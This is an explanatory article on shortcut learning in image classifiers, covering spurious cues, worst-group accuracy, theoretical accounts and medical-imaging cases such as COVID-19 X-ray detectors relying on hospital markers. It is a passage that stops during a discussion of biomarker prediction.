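# Shortcut learning in neural networks and how to remove shortcuts from training data

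## What a shortcut is and how it gets into training data

Shortcut learning is a common failure of neural networks, the programs behind most image recognition and language software. A network learns a task from examples, and it often picks up a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in those examples. In a photo, for instance, it may rely on the background and make little use of what it is supposed to identify. Test photos from the same source contain the same cue, so the network scores well on them, but it fails when the cue changes. Researchers also discuss the problem under the names spurious correlation, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, the last after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' faces.

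The usual example of a shortcut involves cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed the labels that a commercial service gave to three photos of cows. For cows on a pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a beach scene, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside photo, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

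Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. They trained a network on animal pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations. It named the wrong animal in 19% of the pictures from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones, though the mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, so the rate still more than doubled at new locations. The new locations differed in lighting and sometimes camera type as well as background, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

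In all these cases, training starts with a set of examples, each paired with the right answer, called its label. A procedure gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The adjustments depend only on this agreement, not on how the network reaches its answers. A feature is any property of an input that the network can compute and use for its prediction, whether or not a person would notice it. A core feature, like the cow's shape, is part of the task as its designers intend it. A spurious cue, like the grass, is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails when a spurious cue changes.

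### Four kinds of decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of where shortcuts sit among all the rules a network might learn. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy dataset of small pictures, each with either a star or a moon. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple three-layer network learned to tell them apart and did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance. The network had learned to classify the pictures by location, whereas people normally go by shape.

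The two tests in this experiment recur throughout the field. Researchers usually split their data at random into a part for training and a part for testing, so that both follow the same probability distribution. This is a same-distribution test (the literature calls it i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). A shifted test uses data in which the link between cue and label is different (in the literature, out-of-distribution or o.o.d.). With these two tests and the training data, Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four kinds:

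| Kind of rule | Example with stars and moons | Training data | Same-distribution test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting | Memorise each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Go by location | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended solution | Go by shape | Works | Works | Works |

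The standard practice of testing on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data catches overfitting but not shortcuts. In the toy problem of telling stars from moons, at least three rules work on such data: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. A network's score therefore doesn't show which rule it learned.

A shifted test can expose a shortcut only if the shift breaks the rule that the network uses. If the tester randomises the size of the objects, a network that counts white pixels will fail, but one that relies on location will still pass. So "works on a shifted test" in the last row has to mean every shift that the designers care about, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that nobody can write down the intended solution for complex problems. They also point out that the network could not have inferred from the training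 pictures that the designers wanted it to use shape.

### A formal definition

The idea can be made more exact. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a definition for a rather different problem, predicting which optimisation algorithm will do best on a given task, but it carries over to photos. Split the input into two parts, *core* and *cue*, and write *y* for the label. The cue is spurious if both of these hold:

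- In training: P(*y* | *core*, *cue*) ≠ P(*y* | *core*)
- In deployment: P(*y* | *core*, *cue*) = P(*y* | *core*)

The bar means "given". In the training data, the cue helps predict the label even when the core feature is already known. In deployment, it adds nothing beyond the core feature. Shortcut learning occurs when the network relies on the cue. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the deployment as much as on the training data, so by this definition grass is not a spurious cue for a network used only on images of cows on Alpine pastures.

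Taken literally, the definition excludes the star-and-moon network. Shape fully determines the label in its training data, so location adds no information once the shape is known. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), gives a wider definition that includes this case. Under it, people decide which features are relevant to the task, and any correlation between the label and another feature is spurious, however strong. What counts as spurious therefore depends entirely on that decision. The two definitions probably differ little for real photos, because a network seldom extracts the core feature without error, so another cue can still help it predict the label.

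### How a cue gets into the data

Some cues appear in training data because they reflect real correlations in the world. Cows graze on grass and ducks swim on water, so even a random sample of photos would contain these pairings. *Navigating Shortcuts* calls such correlations world-induced. Collecting more data of the same sort will not remove them. The survey also stresses that they are spurious only relative to a task, so for someone classifying habitats, the background is the core feature and the animal is the spurious one.

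Other correlations come from the way people collected the data. If all the waterbird photos came from one photographer who signs every picture, the signature predicts "waterbird", though no such link exists in nature. Hospitals produce many such cues. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) uses chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from one system and 1.2% of those from the other, and a network could identify the system from the scan alone more than 99.9% of the time. A metal token that staff place on the patient can be enough to identify the hospital.

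Objects given to patients can also become shortcuts. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues mention a model that took safety blankets in CT scans as evidence of a fracture, because patients staying in the hospital had been given them. They cite no source for this, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. In the skin photos they used, coloured bandages appear in half of the images of benign growths but only 0.5% of the images of malignant ones.

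Clothing can also become a shortcut, even when it is only indirectly related to the label. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues examined a network that predicts hair colour in CelebA, a large dataset of celebrity portraits. Heatmaps of the image regions behind its predictions showed that the network used collars as evidence that a person was not blond, a cue few people would have thought to check for. The dataset contains many men in suits, and most of its men have dark hair, so collars correlate with dark hair.

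Some cues are invisible to people, such as the faint traces that cameras and image software leave in the pixels. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested for these traces in 47 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict from the numbers how each picture had been taken or processed. With some encoders, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time about which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used. To test for the make of the camera, they masked 95% of each picture so that the classifier could not infer the make from the subject. It still identified the make with more than 20% accuracy for every encoder trained on images paired with captions, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine makes.

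The traces an encoder retains can be a shortcut only if they correlate with the labels. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that they do. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, football photos tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land, and photos of birds differ from photos of kitchens in exposure time. In ImageNet, a labelled collection used to develop much of computer vision, JPEG settings correlate very weakly with the class of the object. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), Stojnić and colleagues measured 0.047 for the common version of ImageNet and 0.067 for a larger one.

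To test whether such correlations matter, they created stronger ones. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and recompressed all the training images, some with their class's setting and the rest with random settings. As they raised the share of images with their class's setting, the network became more accurate on test images with the same link between class and compression, and less accurate on the original test images. This matches the star-and-moon result, except that no human inspector would find this cue by looking at the images.

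When the link was weak, accuracy on the original images barely dropped, so ImageNet's natural JPEG correlation probably reduces accuracy very little by itself. It still affects what a network learns. A network trained on the original ImageNet could tell JPEG settings apart better than one trained on images with random compression, which could barely do so. Training on generated images doesn't solve the problem either. Networks trained on images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were about as sensitive to compression as those trained on real photos, even though all the generated images had the same JPEG settings. Stojnić and colleagues suspect that the generator reproduces traces from its own training data.

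### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

In most real datasets, nobody knows exactly which cues are present or how strong they are, so it is hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. Researchers therefore often use datasets to which they have added a cue themselves. The best known is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photos and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each image is labeled "waterbird" or "landbird", and its background is either water (an ocean or lake) or forest. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are in forest.

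A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious cue. Here, label and background give four groups of very unequal size, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Such a small group barely affects average accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A classifier that used only the background would average 95% on data with the training proportions but get 0% on its worst group. Their network trained in the standard way averaged 97.3% and got 60.0% on its worst group, so it had evidently learned something about birds but still relied heavily on the background.

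The Waterbirds test set splits each type of bird equally between land and water backgrounds, so that accuracy on the small groups can be measured reliably. Average accuracy is then calculated by weighting each group by its share of the training data. The test set could be balanced this way because its images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. When CelebA is divided by hair colour and gender, the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images, and more of these can't be made by cutting and pasting.

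### A constructed example

Waterbirds fixes the strength of the cue, but the strength of the core feature depends on how much a given network can learn from the bird. An example that fixes both makes exact calculations easier. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photos of people at work, 5,000 of cooks and 5,000 of mechanics. The uniform's colour matches the label in 95% of the photos of each occupation, with white for cooks and blue for mechanics. The core feature is the work the person is doing, which is harder to make out and gives the right label in 90% of the photos of each occupation. Within each occupation, the errors of the two features are independent, so the work is equally likely to indicate the wrong label whether or not the colour does.

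| | Colour agrees with label | Colour misleads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work gives the right label | 8,550 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Work misleads | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The four groups are 4,750 cooks in white, 250 cooks in blue, 4,750 mechanics in blue and 250 mechanics in white.

Uniform colour meets the training half of Tanaka and colleagues' definition because it adds a great deal to what the work already shows about whether someone is a cook. In the training data, the work points to a cook in 5,000 photos, and the person is a cook in 90% of them. That share is 99.4% (4,275 photos) among the 4,300 with a white uniform, but only 32.1% (225 photos) among the 700 with a blue one. If the classifier is then used at a company that hands out white and blue uniforms at random, colour adds nothing, because when the work points to a cook, the person is a cook 90% of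 the time in either colour.

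## Why networks take the shortcut

A network can come to rely on a spurious cue for two reasons. The cue may predict the label better than the core feature does in the training data, so any method that fits those data well will use it. Or the cue may be less predictive but easier to extract. A different network or training procedure might overcome a preference for easy cues, but it won't prevent reliance on a more predictive cue unless the data or the training objective also changes.

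### When the best predictor follows the cue

In the photos of cooks and mechanics, the cue is the better evidence. Training a classifier usually means minimising the log loss, the average of −ln *p* over the training examples, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is lowest for a network that outputs the true probability of each label given everything in the photo.

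These probabilities are easy to calculate here from log-odds. A feature's log-odds are the natural logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong:

- Uniform colour: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94
- Work: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20

Because the errors in the two features are independent and the occupations are equally common, the log-odds from the two features can be added. If a person in white seems to be cooking, both features favour "cook" and the total is 5.14, a probability of 99.4%, which matches the count of photos. If a person in white seems to be repairing an engine, the log-odds partly cancel, leaving 0.75 in favour of "cook", a probability of 67.9%.

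So the best possible predictor follows the uniform's colour whenever the colour and the work point to different jobs. It gives the same answers as a rule that uses only the colour, so it is wrong about every cook in blue and every mechanic in white. At the company that hands out uniforms at random, it would be right only half the time, while a rule that used only the work would be right 90% of the time.

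The training objective penalises that better rule. A network that ignored colour could not get its log loss below 0.325, while one that used both features could reach 0.119. More photos of the same kind would not help, because they would contain the same proportions. The best predictor would follow the work over colour if colour matched the label in fewer than 90% of the photos, or if there were a second core feature as reliable as the work, with independent errors. Together, the two core features would have log-odds of 4.39, enough to outweigh colour.

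### Predictivity and availability

This calculation assumes a network can extract both features equally well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption and distinguish two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data (0.95 for the uniform and 0.90 for the work). Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

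To vary the two separately, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data. Each example began as two numbers, *z*<sub>s</sub> for the cue and *z*<sub>c</sub> for the core feature, and the sign of each matched the label with a chosen probability. They turned these into an input of 100 numbers:

*x* = α<sub>s</sub> *z*<sub>s</sub> *w*<sub>s</sub> + α<sub>c</sub> *z*<sub>c</sub> *w*<sub>c</sub>

Here *w*<sub>s</sub> and *w*<sub>c</sub> are fixed random directions, and each α sets how strongly its feature appears in the input. Raising α<sub>s</sub> makes the cue more available but no more predictive, because its sign matches the label as often as before.

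After training, they gave the network 900 combinations of the two numbers and measured how far its answers followed the cue rather than the core feature. They then subtracted the same measure for the statistically optimal classifier. The difference, which they call shortcut bias, is zero for a network that uses the cue only as much as the cue's predictivity justifies.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the more available one. When a less predictive feature was available enough, they favoured it over the more predictive one, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, showed relatively little of this bias. Adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear step, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, was enough to produce it.

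Hermann and colleagues also proved that the bias is absent in linear networks and present in ReLU networks. They conclude from this that it is inevitable in nonlinear networks, but the proof covers only very wide two-layer networks and relies on several approximations.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They drew a circle and a square in each image and used the colour of each shape to represent one feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. This may partly explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photo than the animal does.

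If the uniform's colour in the cook example matched the label in only 85% of the photos, its log-odds would fall to 1.73, and the best predictor would rely on the work. A real network might still rely on the uniform because it is a large patch of a single colour.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple rules even when more complex ones would predict as well or better. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by training networks on images of simple shapes in which cues such as colour, shape and size always varied together. One class might contain only small red squares, for example, so a network could classify every image correctly using any one of the three cues. They then tested the networks on images that mixed the cues, such as a small blue triangle, so that each network's answer showed which cue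 it had used.

All three types of network tested relied on colour, with almost 100% accuracy when colour defined the correct answer. Two of them scored at chance, a third, on every other cue. The other, a ResNet, also relied somewhat on size, shape and orientation, in that order. On photos of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender and then on age, though no cue dominated as colour had. A network trained to estimate age could therefore judge people by ethnicity instead if the two were correlated in its training data.

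Scimeca and colleagues explain the order of preference by how many ways a network can implement each rule. Many settings of the network's internal numbers, called weights, fit the training data equally well. Earlier theoretical work had found that exponentially more settings implement a rule with a short description than one with a long description. Training starts from random weights, so it is more likely to end at a rule that many settings implement. In the experiments, settings that relied on the preferred cues did take up far more of the space of possible weights. The preferences also correlated with estimates of each cue's complexity, although these are rough because the length of the shortest description can't be computed exactly.

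### Gradient starvation

Once a network has learned an easy cue, the training signal for learning other cues weakens. Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. For the log loss, an example contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so examples it already classifies correctly with high confidence contribute little.

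Suppose a model of the cooks and mechanics has one weight for colour and one for work. Before training, *p* is 0.5 for every photo. The work gives the right label in 9,000 photos, and each of these pushes the work's weight up by 0.5. Each of the other 1,000 pushes it down by 0.5, so the net push is 4,000 upward.

Now suppose the model first learns to use colour as well as possible. Then *p* is 0.95 for the 9,500 photos where colour agrees with the label, and 0.05 for the 500 where it doesn't. Each group contributes 380 to the net push on the work's weight. The total of 760 is 19% of the initial push, and half of it comes from 5% of the photos. If colour matched the label in every photo, the push would shrink towards zero as the model grew more confident.

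Researchers call this gradient starvation. Hermann and colleagues credit Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) with a theory of it, in which a network that minimises the log loss learns only some of the predictive features. Hermann and colleagues object that the theory's measure of a feature's strength mixes predictivity with availability.

### A proof for the XOR problem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a network can learn an easy cue first and that this cue can then hinder learning of the core feature. Each input is a list of *d* values, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither value alone helps predict the label. The third value is the spurious cue, which equals the label except in a small share λ of the examples.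 The remaining values are noise.

The network has two layers with ReLU activations and small initial weights. It trains by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly at each step to reduce the loss on a fresh batch of examples. Putting a little more weight on the third value improves the network's answers immediately, but putting more on the first helps only in combination with weight on the second, so the gradient towards the XOR rule is much weaker at first.

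The cue's weight therefore grows exponentially. Soon the network classifies nearly all the examples correctly and confidently, so the gradient shrinks and the network stops making progress on the XOR rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that after about log(*d*)/η steps, where η is the step size, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue agrees with the label and 0% on those where it misleads. This happens even when the network has roughly as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the cue.

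The full proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer, so it doesn't cover a dataset with a fixed 5% of exceptions. Only the part about the cue's early growth holds for a fixed λ. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that, with a fixed λ, the network eventually learns the XOR rule as well and keeps the cue, using separate groups of neurons for each. This would help justify remedies that assume a network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight.

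### Whether networks later abandon shortcuts

If networks can learn the core feature late, it would be useful to know how late. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose a formula based on weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the weights a little at each step. Their theory assumes that a shortcut and a rule based on core features both fit the training data, that the network reaches the shortcut first, and that the shortcut needs larger weights. Weight decay then gradually pulls the network away from the shortcut, and the delay is proportional to

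(1/γ) × ln(*V*<sub>shortcut</sub> / *V*<sub>core</sub>)

where each *V* is the sum of the squared weights under that rule, and γ is the rate at which this sum shrinks. If it shrinks by 0.01% per step, for example, a tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 steps. The theory predicts that a network will keep the shortcut if weight decay is weak, drop it after a delay if decay is moderate, and learn little at all if decay is strong.

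The argument is contradictory. Weight decay favours the core features only if the shortcut needs larger weights, but Truong and Truong say the network reaches the shortcut first partly because the shortcut needs smaller weights.

The experiments only partly support the theory. Truong and Truong added coloured borders to CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, so that the border matched the class 95% of the time. On photos without borders, a small network was 58–69% accurate with weak weight decay, 55–58% with moderate decay and 26–44% with strong decay. It therefore did best with weak decay, where the theory predicts that the shortcut will persist. A larger network did best with moderate decay, as the theory predicts, reaching 78.1% against 73.9% with weak and 74.7% with strong decay. In another version of that network, the weights shrank just as much but accuracy reached only 50.5%,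 so smaller weights don't guarantee a better rule.

The delay on these photos did not vary with weight decay as the formula predicts. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between about 7% and 9% at every setting. According to Truong and Truong, such failures happen when shortcuts and core features do not differ clearly in the size of their weights, but this explanation gives little guidance for a new set of photos.

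One experiment tested how the strength of the cue, a border on the photos, affects learning. When the border matched the class half the time, accuracy on borderless photos was 78.2%. It fell to 58.5% when the border matched 95% of the time, and to 10.2%, about chance for ten classes, when it always matched. So longer training seems unlikely to help if the cue has no exceptions.

### Texture or shape

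Researchers have argued for years about whether networks recognise objects mainly by texture. In 2019, Geirhos and others published an experiment with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. People mostly went by shape, while convolutional networks, then the standard kind for images, mostly went by texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), the widely used ResNet-50 typically chooses the texture in 70–80% of such cases. The usual measure is shape bias, which *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives as

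shape bias = *N*<sub>shape</sub> / (*N*<sub>shape</sub> + *N*<sub>texture</sub>)

where each *N* is the number of images that the network classified correctly by that cue.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture had an advantage because it filled the background as well as the object. It also carried colours and bits of outline from its source image. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

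Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the images are hard to recognise. In the one that combines a bear with a clock, the bear is not visible. They also note that the score is only a ratio, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed cues one at a time instead of setting them against each other. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was suppressed, 83% when overall shape was suppressed and only 28% when local shape was suppressed. In the local shape test, a ResNet-50 with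 a modern training recipe kept 62%, and the 20 human participants kept 76%.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture. But the comparison is uneven because, by their own measures, the smoothing filter, at nearly the same settings, left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Removing texture more thoroughly might have reduced the networks' performance more. The experiment does show that the networks use more than texture and that training greatly affects the result.

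In September 2026, Kato, He and colleagues published a larger comparison in the journal *iScience*. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that the team tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some versions showed only a black silhouette, some only a texture such as fur, and some a field of small objects that kept the inner details but destroyed the outline. None of the networks fully matched the human pattern, and all did worse than people when shown only the silhouette.

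The new study supports the older view that networks use overall form less than people do. This is compatible with the results of Burgert and colleagues, since a network that relies on local details would do badly on silhouettes whether those details are textures or small pieces of outline. The evidence that networks prefer local detail is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prefer texture in particular. Relying on local detail often works well, but Hermann and colleagues note that a network that relies on texture might mistake a hairless cat, with its wrinkled skin, for an elephant.

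### Predicting which cue will win

Someone who suspects a cue can start by counting how often it matches the label within each class. If the log-odds of a match are higher than the combined log-odds of all the core features, a well-trained network will probably follow the cue. The core features are rarely labelled, so their log-odds may need to be estimated roughly, for example from a network's accuracy on images with the cue masked out. If the cue always matches the label, the network may learn little else.

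When the cue is weaker evidence than the core feature, whether a network relies on it depends on availability. Networks are most likely to rely on colours and large areas such as backgrounds, especially when the core feature is small or depends on a combination of details. Researchers can also test before training which feature a network is likely to favour. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), cited by Hermann and colleagues, gave networks two equally predictive features. The networks usually favoured the one that a linear classifier could read more accurately from the untrained network's internal values.

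Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied more on colour and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture, so a ranking of cues from everyday photos may not apply to other types of image. These predictions also cover only cues that someone has thought of. In the face experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, ethnicity, gender and age together did not account for the networks' perfect score on images like the training data, so the networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled.

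## What a shortcut does to a reported result

A reported score usually comes from a same-distribution test, and the photos of cooks and mechanics show how misleading it can be. The table compares a classifier that uses only the uniform's colour with one that uses only the work. It gives their accuracy on new photos from three places: the original source, the company that hands out uniforms at random, and a company where most cooks wear blue and most mechanics wear white, so that the old colour rule holds for only 5% of people.

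| | Same-distribution test | Colour random | Colour reversed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Work only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The best possible predictor would get the same scores as the colour classifier, because it gives the same answers.

The ordinary test therefore ranks the wrong classifier first for any workplace where colour matches the job less than 90% of the time. In 1,000 test photos, the colour classifier would lead by about 50 correct answers, give or take 12. That lead would be statistically significant, and a larger test set would only make it more so.

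People use scores like this to claim that a model will work elsewhere, that the data contain a certain signal, or that one method is better than another. The colour classifier's 95% supports none of these claims. The classifier fails at other companies. It would score just as well if every photo hid what the person was doing, so its score isn't evidence that the photos show people's jobs through their work. It also scores higher than a far more reliable classifier.

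### Whether a model will work elsewhere

Zech and colleagues, whose networks could identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from, also measured how this affected pneumonia detection. They trained on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept scans from a third hospital system, in Indiana, for testing. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

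The network trained on scans from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the two combined, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. It got only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined score can be higher than both because it also depends on how the network ranks scans from different hospitals against each other. Recognising the hospital helps with that ranking, because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the scans with pneumonia but only 20% of those without. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

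Networks trained at a single hospital scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH. Training on data from both hospitals therefore barely changed how well a network found pneumonia within either one, even though the combined score was much higher.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

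| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same-distribution test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The ranking on the Indiana data is the exact reverse of the ranking on the same-distribution test. The Indiana data included only 39 scans with pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. But the drop from the third column to the fourth was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets, and the balanced set showed almost no drop.

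Building a model for a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell whether a portable scan was made on the wards or in the emergency department, and it was correct for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours, with air showing as white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

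Early attempts to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays had a more extreme version of the same flaw. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues built a similar dataset from 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. For comparison, they built another from 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from the Valencia region of Spain.

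*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave's doctoral thesis (2024), gives the fuller results. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from it and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Those trained on the Spanish images had an AUC of 0.995 on Spanish test images and 0.70 on the first dataset. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so on the other dataset the first networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing and the second lost 60%. Taking all the images from one region did not prevent the problem, perhaps because the positive and negative images still came from different collections and periods.

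DeGrave checked other explanations for the gap. It also appeared with nine other network designs, including three made specifically for COVID-19. To test whether the gap arose because the images from publications showed unusually clear cases, DeGrave counted the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them, and the gap remained.

More direct evidence came from editing the images. X-rays carry markers that label the left or right side of the body, and the style of these markers varied between sources. DeGrave and colleagues replaced the marker in one COVID-negative image with one from a positive image, and the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. Swapping other patches of the same size usually had much less effect, and a test on a random sample of images confirmed that the networks used the markers.

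Removing the markers by training networks on only the central 75% of each image did not improve their performance at other hospitals, probably because they could use other cues instead. DeGrave got better results by training networks on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and period. Although this dataset had only about a twentieth as many images as the larger Spanish one, the AUC on the first dataset rose from 0.70 to 0.80.

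Even the scores at other hospitals may have been too high. In both of the original datasets, men made up a larger share of the positive cases, and the positioning of positive and negative patients differed in similar ways. A network that learned these cues from one dataset could therefore still benefit from them in the other. DeGrave concludes that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is an inference, since the experiments did not measure how much each cue contributed. But because datasets can share cues, a good score at a second hospital does not rule out a shortcut.

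According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for COVID-19 imaging, and shortcut learning was a major reason. Newer models for chest X-rays may have related problems. *RoentMod* (2026) used an image generator to add signs of one disease to scans with no abnormal findings, and existing models then also raised their estimates for other diseases. Some of this may be reasonable, because lung diseases often occur together, but a model that is supposed to report each disease separately should not infer one from another.

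### Whether the data contain the signal

Shortcuts can also make it look as if researchers have discovered something. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans, using more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a large study of osteoarthritis. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. It is implausible that a knee shows whether someone drinks beer, but the same scores for a more plausible trait might have been mistaken for a medical finding.

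ZME Science reports that networks could identify a patient's sex from the X-rays with 98.7% accuracy, the clinic with 98.2% and the patient's race with 92.1%. They could also identify the year of the X-ray. Any of these could correlate with diet. Hill and colleagues tried to remove the effects of known confounders, such as the clinic and the maker of the X-ray machine. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes these attempts as "only marginally successful", because the networks used other patterns instead. Hill and colleagues also caution that being able to learn a cue doesn't prove that a network used it for another task, so it remains unclear which clues the networks used to identify the beer drinkers.

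A test at another hospital might not expose this kind of error. If men drink more beer than women and a network can recognise men by their knees, it will predict who drinks beer better than chance at almost any hospital, even if beer leaves no trace in the knee.

A study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* found a less obvious version of the problem in networks that analyse cancer images. Doctors choose some cancer treatments according to biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene. Identifying these biomarkers normally requires a molecular test. Microscope images of the tumour are cheaper, and many researchers have trained networks to predict biomarkers from them. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and others examined such networks using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?*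 (2026).

One of the biomarkers was a mutation in the gene BRAF. In colorectal cancer, it often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), an accumulation of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A network that recognises MSI can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well without detecting any effect of the mutation itself. To check for this, Dawood and colleagues scored the networks separately within subgroups, for instance only on tumours with MSI. MSI can't help to tell those tumours apart, because they all have it. The networks' accuracy was substantially lower within the subgroups.

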